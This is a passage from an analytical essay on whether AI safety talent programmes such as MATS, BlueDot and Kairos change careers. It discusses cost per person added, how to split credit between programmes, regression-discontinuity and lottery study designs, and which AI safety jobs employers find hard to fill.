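| Total cost | $5,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost per person placed | $62,500 | $5,000 |
| Cost per person added | $500,000 | about $6,700 |

The course adds more people than the fellowship, despite its much lower placement rate. The fellowship costs 12.5 times as much as the course per placement and 75 times as much per person added.

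The fellowship may still be worth the money if it also brings forward the careers of the other 70. Replying to *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, the audit of 17 programmes, Ryan Kidd wrote that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. If the 70 each started six months sooner, and the ten additional people each stayed for five years, the fellowship would add 35 + 50 = 85 years of work. That comes to about $59,000 per year of work, before salaries.

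However, filling a job with a new person doesn't always mean more work gets done, because, as Thomas-Walters points out, the employer might otherwise have hired someone equally good. If that were true for half of the ten additional people, the field could gain as few as five workers, depending on what the displaced candidates did instead. The audit found only one organisation, 80,000 Hours, that had come close to checking this. It reported 15 hires of people the employer had not otherwise been considering.

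### What the existing estimates leave out

The simplest way to estimate a programme's effect is to ask its alumni. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This is presumably 78% of those who had published, since only 68% of respondents had published any alignment research.

The 78% figure is hard to interpret because it combines "possibly" with "probably". If everyone in the 78% chose "possibly" and meant a one-in-four chance, about 20% of the publications depended on MATS. If they all chose "probably" and meant three in four, about 59% did. The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post, and someone who would not have written a particular post without MATS might still have had the same career.

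Of the alumni who replied to the survey, 30% said they would have taken part in MATS without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thought this might be the survey's most significant finding, because people that motivated are the most likely to have gone into research anyway. The suspicion is reasonable, but someone might be willing to work unpaid at MATS because they see no other way into the field.

MATS also asked whether it had harmed anyone's career, which few programmes seem to do. One respondent said the experience had made them feel out of place and had slowed their involvement in AI safety. Another said they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and wasn't sure the change was a good one. People with bad experiences are probably less likely to fill in a programme's survey, so estimates of impact rarely account for the harm done to them.

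A programme's impact also depends on how it helped people. In a 2025 alumni survey described on the unsigned website about MATS's selection, 32 people mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Better skills make someone a better researcher, but a stronger CV may only help them get a job that another candidate would otherwise have taken. It does also save employers some of the work of finding good people.

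Other programmes have compared careers with earlier plans, judged careers one by one, or surveyed participants before and after.

| Method | Example | Why it may be too high | Why it may be too low | Likely overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking alumni | MATS's 78% | Grateful and successful people reply more often | People may not notice all the help they got | Too high |
| Comparing careers with plans on application | BlueDot's 20 people | Some people without plans would have found the field as it grew | Some people with plans would have given up | Could be either |
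| Judging individual careers | Arb's 7.9% | The evaluator can see that a career changed, but not why | It misses careers that only sped up | Too high for conversions, too low for total benefit |
| Surveys before and after | Kairos's programmes | Enthusiasm may fade before anyone changes jobs | Some effects come later | Too high |

Kairos's surveys have an advantage over asking alumni years later, because participants record their plans at the start instead of having to remember them. But a programme that raises participants' enthusiasm only briefly could get excellent survey results while changing few careers.

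Programmes could make self-reports more reliable by asking applicants, before announcing decisions, how likely they would be to work in AI safety if rejected. They could then check the answers against what rejected applicants did. If rejected applicants put their chances at 40% on average but 55% of them entered the field, the admitted applicants were probably too pessimistic as well. To discourage people from exaggerating their commitment, programmes would have to hide these answers from whoever selects participants.

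### Several programmes can claim the same career

Suppose 40 people get jobs in AI safety. Of these, 25 belonged to a student group, 20 took a BlueDot course, 15 did SPAR and 20 did MATS. The programmes would report 80 placements between them, and a donor who added up their reports would think the field had gained 80 people instead of 40.

A shared list of names would remove the duplicates. Kairos hopes that its Talent Commons database will eventually track the impact of field-building programmes, and it could do this well if it recorded every programme a person had attended. But knowing that someone attended both a student group and MATS still doesn't settle how much credit each deserves. Imagine a student whose chance of entering the field depends on both:

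| Programmes attended | Chance of entering the field |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Student group only | 20% |
| MATS only | 40% |
| Both | 80% |

Together, the group and MATS raise the student's chance by 70 percentage points, from 10% to 80%. Without the group, the chance would fall from 80% to 40%, so the group can claim 40 points. Without MATS, it would fall from 80% to 20%, so MATS can claim 60. Both claims are correct, but they add up to 100 points, which is 30 more than the two programmes achieve together.

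The opposite can happen too. If either programme alone would have raised the chance to 80%, removing just one would make no difference. Neither would get any credit under this method, even though the student needed at least one of them to reach that chance.

The simplest way to share the credit is to split it equally, giving each programme 35 points. This is easy to do but gives a single evening's talk as much credit as a three-month fellowship. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, takes account of how much each programme contributes. It averages what a programme adds over every order in which the programmes could arrive:

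*Student group: (10 + 40) ÷ 2 = 25 points*

*MATS: (30 + 60) ÷ 2 = 45 points*

The group adds 10 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes after MATS, while MATS adds 30 if it comes first and 60 if it comes after the group. Averaging the two orders gives the group 25 points and MATS 45, which add up to the 70 points they produce together. However, for someone who attended four programmes, this method needs the chance of entering the field after each of 16 possible combinations, including none, and nobody knows those chances. A cruder alternative is to ask alumni to divide 100 points among everything that influenced them, but many would probably give too much credit to the most recent or prestigious programme.

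A funder thinking of closing the student group should use the full 40 points, because that is what the student would lose. For comparing costs across programmes, it is better to use shares that add up to the programmes' combined effect. If the group spends $500 on the student and MATS spends $50,000, crediting the group with all 40 points makes it seem to cost only $1,250 per person added, because that figure leaves out what MATS spends.

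Coefficient Giving funds organisations at every stage, so it could often avoid dividing the credit. In this example, it could divide the $50,500 spent on the student by the 0.7 people gained and get about $72,000 per person. A real calculation would also have to include the money spent on people who dropped out.

### Following the people who were turned away

A better estimate needs a comparison with similar people who did not take part. None of the 17 audited programmes had published one, and ML4Good has only promised to try. The closest example the audit found in the wider effective altruism movement was Fodor and Tidmarsh's 2024 study of its regional conferences. They compared changes among attendees with changes among non-attendees, which removes the effect of trends that influence both groups. They did not use the conferences' admissions decisions, which might have provided a closer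 comparison.

Selective programmes reject most applicants, so they already know of people who could be compared with their fellows. Comparing fellows with all rejected applicants would overstate the programme's effect, because the fellows had stronger applications. For example, if 80% of fellows and 30% of all rejected applicants entered the field, most of that 50-point gap might come from selection. Among applicants who narrowly missed a place, the share entering the field might be 65%, which would leave a gap of 15 points.

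Thomas-Walters proposes a more exact version called a regression discontinuity design. An evaluator plots each applicant's score against whether they later worked in AI safety, then fits one line to applicants above the admission cutoff and another to those below it. Both lines will usually slope upwards, because stronger applicants are more likely to enter the field with or without the programme. The size of any jump between the lines at the cutoff is the programme's estimated effect.

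The main outcome would be full-time AI safety work 18 months after the decision, and the secondary outcome would be publications. An evaluator can find both online without a survey. A programme could study past applicants if it got their permission or documented a legitimate interest in using their data. For future applicants, it could add a consent tick box to the application form.

There is some evidence that people close to the cutoff are similar. The audit cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers and later revised the ratings. The average rating barely changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two junior researchers who did best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

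At Yale, Jessica McCurdy and Thomas Woodside noticed that a few people who had barely got into their effective altruism group's fellowship became extremely engaged. They then found no correlation between application scores and later engagement. Range restriction may partly explain this, since they could presumably examine only admitted applicants. Comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff would be valid even if scores predicted engagement, as long as nothing apart from admission changes suddenly at the cutoff.

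MATS would be harder to study this way because its mentors make the final choice. According to *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, another part of the unsigned website, the application score mainly decided who reached the mentors in summer 2026. Comparing applicants just above and just below the score cutoff would reveal almost nothing about the programme's effect, since hardly anyone just above it became a fellow.

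The 63 people on that summer's waiting list are a far better comparison group than the other 2,000 applicants, because at least one mentor had wanted each of them. They were probably a little weaker on average than those admitted, and some may have got in later.

Since MATS mainly aims to speed up careers, an evaluator should also record when each person started working in the field. Suppose 60% of fellows and 30% of near misses work in the field during the first year, 80% and 60% during the second, and 80% and 75% during the third. Looking only at the third year would show a gap of five percentage points. Adding the gaps for all three years gives 30 + 20 + 5 = 55 extra years of work for every 100 fellows.

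### How many people would a study need?

If a programme chose at random among equally good applicants, it could simply compare the share of each group that entered the field. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is roughly:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who enter the field with and without the programme. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding an effect when none exists. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the stated size. For a rise from 60% to 80%, n is 7.84 × 0.40 ÷ 0.04, or about 80.

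| Enter the field without the programme | With the programme | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | about 80 |
| 5% | 20% | about 75 |
| 70% | 80% | about 290 |
| 75% | 80% | about 1,090 |

One large cohort might therefore be enough to detect a big effect. MATS takes about 120 fellows at a time, so it could allocate 80 of the places by lottery among 160 similar applicants. Alternatively, it could allocate 20 places by lottery in each of four cohorts. Without a lottery, it could compare the 126 people who got offers in summer 2026 with the 63 who narrowly missed out. That comparison would have about 82% power to detect the same rise, though part of any gap would reflect the mentors' choices. A regression discontinuity study usually needs several times as many people as a lottery, because it has to separate the effect of admission from the effect of a higher score.

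LASR Labs takes only 12 to 16 people per cohort, so measuring its effect would take at least five cohorts or a joint study with other programmes. A joint study could estimate the average effect of a fellowship, but that average might not reveal one very good programme among several mediocre ones.

Small studies can also do damage if people misread them. Suppose a study of 80 fellows and 80 non-fellows found that 80% of the fellows and 70% of the non-fellows entered the field. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +23 percentage points. Some readers might conclude that the fellowship didn't work, although the result would be consistent with a very large benefit.

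Rejected applicants are also hard to use as a comparison group because they often get into similar programmes, as yeedrag did. Others reapply to the same programme, and some may be accepted the following year.

If half of the people who lost the lottery joined another fellowship that also raised their chances of entering the field from 60% to 80%, then 70% of those who lost would enter the field. The gap between winners and losers would shrink from 20 points to 10, and the study would need about 290 people in each group.

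The smaller gap would still be useful to someone deciding whether to fund MATS, because those other fellowships would exist without it. To estimate what a fellowship does for someone who would otherwise have none, the evaluator would divide the ten-point gap by the 50-percentage-point difference in participation, which again gives 20 points. Throughout, the evaluator should keep each person in the group the lottery put them in, because moving people who later found a fellowship into the other group would bring back the selection problem that the lottery removed.

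### Would programmes agree to it?

In the discussion of the audit, one commenter thought a lottery could be unfair because the best applicant might lose a place by chance at a critical point in their career. Another replied that rankings near the top are mostly noise, so a programme could announce the lottery in advance and give the losers a certificate saying they had been good enough. A programme could also admit its clear favourites first and use the lottery only for the remaining places. This answers most of the ethical objection, because many near-equal applicants already miss out for arbitrary reasons.

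Kidd had more practical objections. MATS doesn't pay its mentors, who choose their own fellows and want only the best. Kidd thought that even slightly weaker fellows could waste mentoring time when there are perhaps only a few years left before AI reaches human level. The most important results, such as new organisations, also take 6 to 18 months to appear.

These are good reasons not to make mentors take randomly chosen fellows. They are weaker objections to a lottery among applicants a mentor would be equally happy to supervise. As Thomas-Walters replied, they don't apply to a study of past applicants. The applicants rejected in 2024 have already had two years to find jobs, so an evaluator could start with them now.

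Surveying rejected applicants would cost little compared with running a programme. One commenter suggested paying them $50 each to complete a survey, which would cost $4,000 for 80 people. Stipends and computing for 120 MATS fellows cost about $5.2 million on current terms.

A more fundamental objection is that applicants near the admission cutoff may account for little of a programme's impact. Someone who has worked with ML4Good said that it runs a cohort of 15 mainly for the best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Comparing the 15th and 16th applicants would miss any effect on those three. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the most difference to those near the cutoff. Either view could be right. Studying applicants near the cutoff can help a funder decide whether to pay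 for 70 places instead of 60, but it can't show whether Marius Hobbhahn would have founded Apollo without MATS.

Donors would also have to trust the results. A commenter with a background in global health worried that a programme could run the analysis privately and publish it only if the results were favourable. To prevent this, the programme could publish its definitions and methods before looking at any outcomes. Someone who didn't know which applicants had been admitted could then decide who counts as working in AI safety.

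Some private evidence may already exist. Kidd said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results, and thought that it might do this better than an independent evaluator who knew less about AI safety. Even if that's true, other donors can't check its work. In November 2026, MATS was also recruiting an Impact Analyst, whose job includes tracking fellows' careers and running causal analyses to guide admissions and growth.

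### Evidence from science fellowships

Researchers have run comparisons like these on training for scientists. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards competitive fellowships to people who have recently finished a doctorate. In *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied all applications from 1980 to 2000, including the unsuccessful ones. They used both a regression discontinuity design and an ordinary statistical comparison.

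Both methods gave similar estimates. A fellowship led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. This implies a typical fellow published about six papers and would have published five of them anyway. A programme that took credit for all six would overstate its effect sixfold.

Careers are closer to what AI safety programmes want to change. *Postdoctoral Fellowships and Career Choice in Science* (Heggeness et al., NBER, 2018) covers 14,276 people who applied for the NIH fellowships between 1996 and 2008, and compares winners with unsuccessful applicants who had very similar applications. A fellowship made people 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points more likely to stay in NIH-funded research, or about one extra person for every 12 to 16 fellowships. It raised the chance of winning a major grant for independent research by 4.6 to 6.1 points. These figures may be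 slightly too high if the reviewers noticed strengths that the data did not capture.

If an AI safety fellowship placed 80% of its fellows in the field, and seven percentage points of that were due to the fellowship, 73% would have entered the field anyway. MATS now gives each fellow $43,200 in stipend and computing. At that rate, each additional person entering the field would cost about $617,000, compared with $216,000 if the effect were 20 points. A study would need about 570 people in each group to detect a seven-point effect.

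The true effect could be larger than at the NIH because someone new to AI safety may know nobody who could supervise them, whereas biomedical applicants already had doctorates and could look for other posts in a large, established profession. It could also be smaller because 10 or 12 weeks is a short time in which to change a career, and the NIH pays for much longer.

Some comparisons have found no benefit. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared medical researchers in Russia who won a presidential grant with rejected applicants. The winners' publications and citations rose no more than those of the rejected applicants. The author then combined the Russian results with studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark and found a small apparent benefit. The author attributed it to the winners having been more productive to begin with,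 and so likely to pull further ahead as their careers developed.

Grants to working scientists are different from mentored fellowships, but the same thing could easily happen in AI safety. Someone who gets into MATS may already have published a paper, found collaborators and started applying for jobs, and would probably have kept advancing faster than a weaker applicant even without the programme. Programmes could check for this by recording how quickly admitted and rejected applicants progressed in the year before applying.

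## Do the programmes train the people employers need?

Employers still report jobs they can't fill, even though research fellowships may now train almost as many people each year as the whole field employs. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on hiring, Weronika Żurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish a research fellowship in 2026. That October, Dewi Erwan, who runs BlueDot Impact, estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people were working full time on making AI go well.

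### How many fellows, and how many jobs?

Neither figure is precise. Żurek does not list the programmes her figure covers, and Kairos and Constellation gave the same range of 2,000 to 2,500 in April 2026, so the two estimates may not be independent. Some of the 2026 fellows are probably on their second fellowship, since Clay found that over a tenth of the fellows he looked up had gone on to another. If the total includes SPAR, many of the fellows are part-time.

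Erwan's figure was a remark in an interview. The best itemised count, McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), lists 67 active organisations doing technical safety work, with about 600 full-time-equivalent staff, and 49 doing policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, with about 500. McAleese guessed the staff numbers from each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work.

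The total of 1,100 is probably too low. It leaves out people who work on safety only part of the time, and readers thought the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were small. One commenter saw that McAleese's newer data had raised the estimates for earlier years, and inferred that the true current number might be one and a half to two times the published one. But part of that rise came from a change of method, because the new model uses each organisation's present staff count for all its earlier years.

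At the growth rates McAleese measured, a field of 1,100 people in 2025 would have grown to about 1,400 a year later, or 2,100 to 2,800 with the commenter's correction. Erwan's guess is therefore plausible, though towards the upper end. Olson (2026) writes in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the AI companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If that is right, few of these people work at those companies.

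A fellow looking for work needs to know how many jobs the field adds each year, which depends on its size and how fast it is growing.

| Assumed workforce in 2025 | Assumed growth | Jobs added in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 21% technical, 30% non-technical | about 280 |
| 2,200 | The same | about 550 |
| 1,100 | 40% overall | about 440 |
| 2,200 | 40% overall | about 880 |

The first two rows use the growth rates from McAleese's models. The 40% is the average rate needed to get from McAleese's 2022 estimate of 400 people to 1,100. It is probably too high because the 2022 estimate covered fewer organisations.

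Employers also replace people who leave, and they have probably hired faster than this in 2026 because donors are giving much more. Some fellows go on to doctorates or return to their old jobs. Even so, there are unlikely to be enough openings for 2,000 or more people. MATS and others report placement rates of around 80%, but these mostly cover people who trained when there were far fewer fellows. The rates are unlikely to hold for everyone who trained in 2026.

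Because each junior research post attracts so many candidates, a newly trained fellow is also more likely to displace someone equally good, whereas training someone for a job that would otherwise stay empty adds a worker to the field.

### Which jobs are hard to fill?

Most of the reported shortages are in jobs that a research fellowship doesn't directly prepare people for. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations' main complaint was a lack of senior people who could supervise others. They found it hardest to develop "research taste" in juniors, meaning the ability to pick promising questions, keep projects to a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. Teichman calls the results a synthesis of impressions, and MATS chose which organisations to approach.

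MATS had conducted 31 similar interviews for a 2024 report, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*. The big labs then wanted experienced "iterators", who run experiments within an existing line of research. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff also wanted "amplifiers", who manage and communicate. Employers still mostly ask for iterators, but most of the technical organisations in the later study expected "connectors", who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it had not specifically checked.

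Research managers are also scarce, according to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026). Its evidence is mainly one person's account, which it says matches what other leaders report. Former project managers and executive coaches can do the job well without being great researchers, but most people who know enough about AI safety would rather do research themselves.

The evidence on generalists is broader. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* cites two surveys of AI safety employers, its own and a grantmaker's. In both, employers had the most trouble filling senior management and operations posts, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff and programme manager. The article gives no sample sizes for either survey. Żurek reached a similar conclusion from five unpublished interviews with senior operations staff and other people's unpublished data.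 Employers want someone both experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly find committed juniors or experienced people who don't share their concerns.

Specialists in finance or law can often come from outside the field, because they need to know little about AI safety. A programme manager who decides which researchers to invite to a workshop needs to know much more.

Not every employer has this problem. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* draws on seven interviews and one written response, mostly from field-building and governance groups, out of about 20 organisations approached. The head of a small research organisation said that operations hiring was not among its main difficulties, because it had filled its last opening through a personal referral. Someone who matches candidates to jobs reported that about half of the roles they filled in a year were related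 to AI safety operations. That confirms demand for such people but doesn't show that they are hard to find.

There is little evidence on policy roles. Teichman found that many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how rules get made, but he did only a few governance interviews. Żurek says unpublished data suggest a need for people with both technical and policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators. The fullest public account of governance hiring that she could find dates from 2023. She counted roughly 15 to 20 policy fellowships, at least a few of which did not fill all their places.

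There is somewhat better evidence that employers need people in information security. Respondents to a 2023 survey of the field's needs often mentioned security experts, and an analysis of 80,000 Hours' job board found that nearly half of the posts at AI labs required security skills. However, job adverts don't show how long posts stay empty. Żurek knows of very few programmes that train people for this work, and she is unsure how much AI systems that are good at cybersecurity will change it.

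MATS and a few other organisations that publish a lot supplied much of the information in Żurek's review, and she warns that this could bias it. They also have an interest in the answer because they are hiring. MATS's job advert *Recruiting Lead* describes a plan to double in size by filling more than 40 full-time posts in a year. Kairos was hiring for ten roles when it announced its $50 million, with base salaries of up to $270,000 for senior staff in the San Francisco Bay Area. When field-builders report a shortage of generalists, they are partly describing their own vacancies. The shortage may be just as real, but some of it would disappear if field-building stopped growing.

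### Hundreds of applicants and an empty post

A shortage of supervisors can leave good applicants without jobs and employers without staff. For example, an organisation with four senior researchers who can each supervise two juniors has room for eight juniors, whether 50 people apply or 5,000. If those places are full and a donor pays for another researcher, the organisation has to find someone who can work alone, and it may turn down hundreds of able people while it looks. Hiring a research manager who enabled each senior researcher to supervise one more junior would create five jobs, including the manager's.

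Organisations with so little time for supervision fear hiring the wrong person. The employers in Teichman's study trusted a reference from a respected colleague more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Fellowships are useful partly because they let employers observe a candidate over a long period, but many employers thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. They wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow. Some suggested replacing the fellowship with a four-week work trial, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

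Generalists face a different obstacle. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, by interviewers who had already studied generalist hiring, draws on conversations with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven leaders and recruiters already in it. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Many applicants to such jobs are unsuitable, and some had used AI to produce CVs that closely matched the advert, then could not discuss their supposed experience on a call. But one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance, which suggests that the problem is not simply a lack of talent.

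Slow and cautious hiring is part of the explanation. One senior candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. That is reasonable when hiring a research director, but an organisation that thinks there are only a few years left should also consider the work left undone while the post is empty.

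Employers also find it hard to judge experience from outside the field. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience had heard several times that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. Żurek wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside the community. A commenter objected that the environmental and labour movements had been organising people for decades, and that AI safety groups were probably looking in the wrong places.

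How serious this is depends on how long a capable outsider needs to learn the field. Several people in the earlier set of interviews thought that a senior professional could learn enough for most generalist jobs in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. A former organiser of AI Safety ANZ doubted this, at least without a lot of individual mentoring, and warned that people who think they understand the field's different worldviews often don't. According to 80,000 Hours, this knowledge is useful in practice because a chief operating officer sometimes has to stand in for the head of the organisation. Both sides could be right about different jobs, since an events manager may be ready within a month but someone who decides which research to fund probably won't be.

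### What changed in 2026

In April 2026, Kairos argued that the shortage of generalists had become larger than the shortage of researchers. Kairos and Constellation responded that summer by bringing 27 people to Berkeley for the first Generator Residency, a three-month programme in which generalists run a project with advice from experienced people. The residents describe their work in *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. One was chief of staff to the founder of a new organisation and spent most of the time recruiting. Another interviewed more than ten managers in the field, many of whom had received no training for the role, and began testing a course for them.

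Several residents built programmes for other kinds of people employers say they need. Lateral Workshop planned to bring experienced professionals to Berkeley for three days in September to meet people in the field and learn about grants for changing career. The Longitude DC Intensive offered 15 technical people eight days in Washington to learn how policy work is done and build a network. The Intensive offers much less than the direct placements in government that Teichman's interviewees recommended, but it could help someone decide whether to apply for one.

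MATS added a founding and field-building track to its autumn programme, which ran for ten weeks from 28 September to 4 December, according to MATS (2026). In one stream, described in MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, some fellows write a first strategy for a new organisation and use it to raise money and find colleagues. Others run workshops for policymakers or try to bring a particular group into AI safety, such as maths olympiad winners or former members of elite military units.

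New founders can also apply to incubators such as Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab and the one Constellation runs. Kairos plans to open another in early 2027 for non-technical projects, which it thinks the existing ones neglect. Żurek found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders, and no incubator had reported a lack of promising applicants. The incubators may still help founders succeed, but it isn't clear that they address a shortage.

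Successif, High Impact Professionals and 80,000 Hours offer people with established careers advice and introductions. 80,000 Hours thinks that many of these people need to learn about the field in a few hours rather than a few weeks, because they have jobs and families. It also encourages employers to try people out as consultants, which takes less effort from both sides than an eight-stage hiring process.

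So far, the programmes have reported little beyond their activities. The Generator residents have described their projects, but neither Kairos nor Constellation has published how many found jobs. The two organisations hoped to place most residents who wanted a job within a year, so the first test of that goal will come in the summer of 2027. The MATS track has only just ended. 80,000 Hours says it has helped many mid-career people move into AI safety but gives no number. A good follow-up would record how long each post had been vacant before a graduate filled it, to help distinguish graduates who met a shortage from those who displaced another candidate.

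Field-builders could also overcorrect. Many of the Generator projects involve recruiting, training or matching other people, so they mostly prepare residents for more field-building. Kairos has noticed many people moving from research into generalist work. If everyone responds to the same essay, junior generalists could soon be as plentiful as junior researchers, while organisations still lack the experienced managers they asked for.

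### Will employers still want junior researchers?

Teichman's interviewees expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years. AI agents can now write whole software features, and experienced engineers get much more out of them than juniors do. Juniors often accept badly designed code that a senior engineer would notice and correct, and a colleague later has to rewrite it.

Those interviews took place at the end of 2025, and the two-to-five-year forecast already looks slow. METR, which tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, based on the hours a skilled person would need for it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software-based tasks. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a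 year and by 70% during a 12-week fellowship. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, and on coding and optimisation, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

Much of a new fellow's work is coding and running experiments that a mentor has already outlined, which is close to what METR tests. A senior researcher with a free hour can use it to supervise a junior, who may one day become a colleague, or to direct several AI agents, which will have results the same day. This makes supervision even scarcer for people starting out.

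In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd of MATS discussed how coding agents reduce the engineering skill that research requires and are starting to weaken the demand for iterators. A philosopher or physicist with good ideas but poor coding skills may now be able to test those ideas alone. Fellowships could respond by spending less time on programming and more on teaching people to choose questions and check an agent's results.

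Kairos is more optimistic about early-career people because it thinks its most promising participants now become useful within months. But how quickly exceptional people can start is little indication of how many ordinary junior posts exist, so the hiring managers' views are a better guide for a typical fellow. A programme that can recognise exceptional people early could reasonably adopt Kairos's view.

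Employers have another reason to keep hiring juniors. 80,000 Hours reports that many organisations train and promote their own early-career staff because outsiders with management experience rarely know the field well enough. One expert would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could represent the organisation's thinking. An employer that stops hiring juniors now may have nobody to promote in two years. Training juniors makes less sense if AI can do most of the senior work by then too.

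I have to leave the size of the change open because nobody seems to have published a count of junior vacancies over time.

80,000 Hours lists thousands of jobs a year on its board, so it could sort past adverts by the experience they required.

### People who train and find no job

A fellow who finds no job has still received a stipend and some training. If half of 2,000 fellows spent 12 weeks full time on a programme and then left the field, they would have worked for a total of about 230 years. Some of that work would have produced useful research, and the skills would help in other careers. But the usual estimates of cost per placement leave out the fellows' time.

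Experienced professionals often fund their own attempts to move into AI safety. Of the 18 people interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, who had worked for 15 years on average, three had received a career grant or a paid fellowship. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Most reported spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences. One said of the field that "there are gates and keys and locks that you don't understand". Seven had at some point felt they could not keep going.

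These interviews can't show how common such experiences are. Most of the 18 came forward after reading an article about problems with hiring, and the interviewers did not separate those who had found work from those still looking. Some of those who gave up may have been right to, if they were more useful in their old profession. Five had begun building something of their own, such as a consultancy, which could turn out well or leave the field with many small, uncoordinated projects.

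BlueDot Impact's career transition grants can cover lost income for a few people, but they don't create jobs. Better feedback for applicants would cost less than grants. Seven interviewees wanted to know why employers had turned them down, because they could not tell whether they lacked a skill or the timing was bad. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* offers two templates for rejection letters that direct people to other ways of contributing.

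Programmes could also be more candid with potential applicants. An engineer may resign after reading that the field urgently needs people, when it really needs people who have already run a team or led a research project. Programmes that publish how many of their graduates found work could also publish how many are still looking, for how long, and what jobs they wanted.
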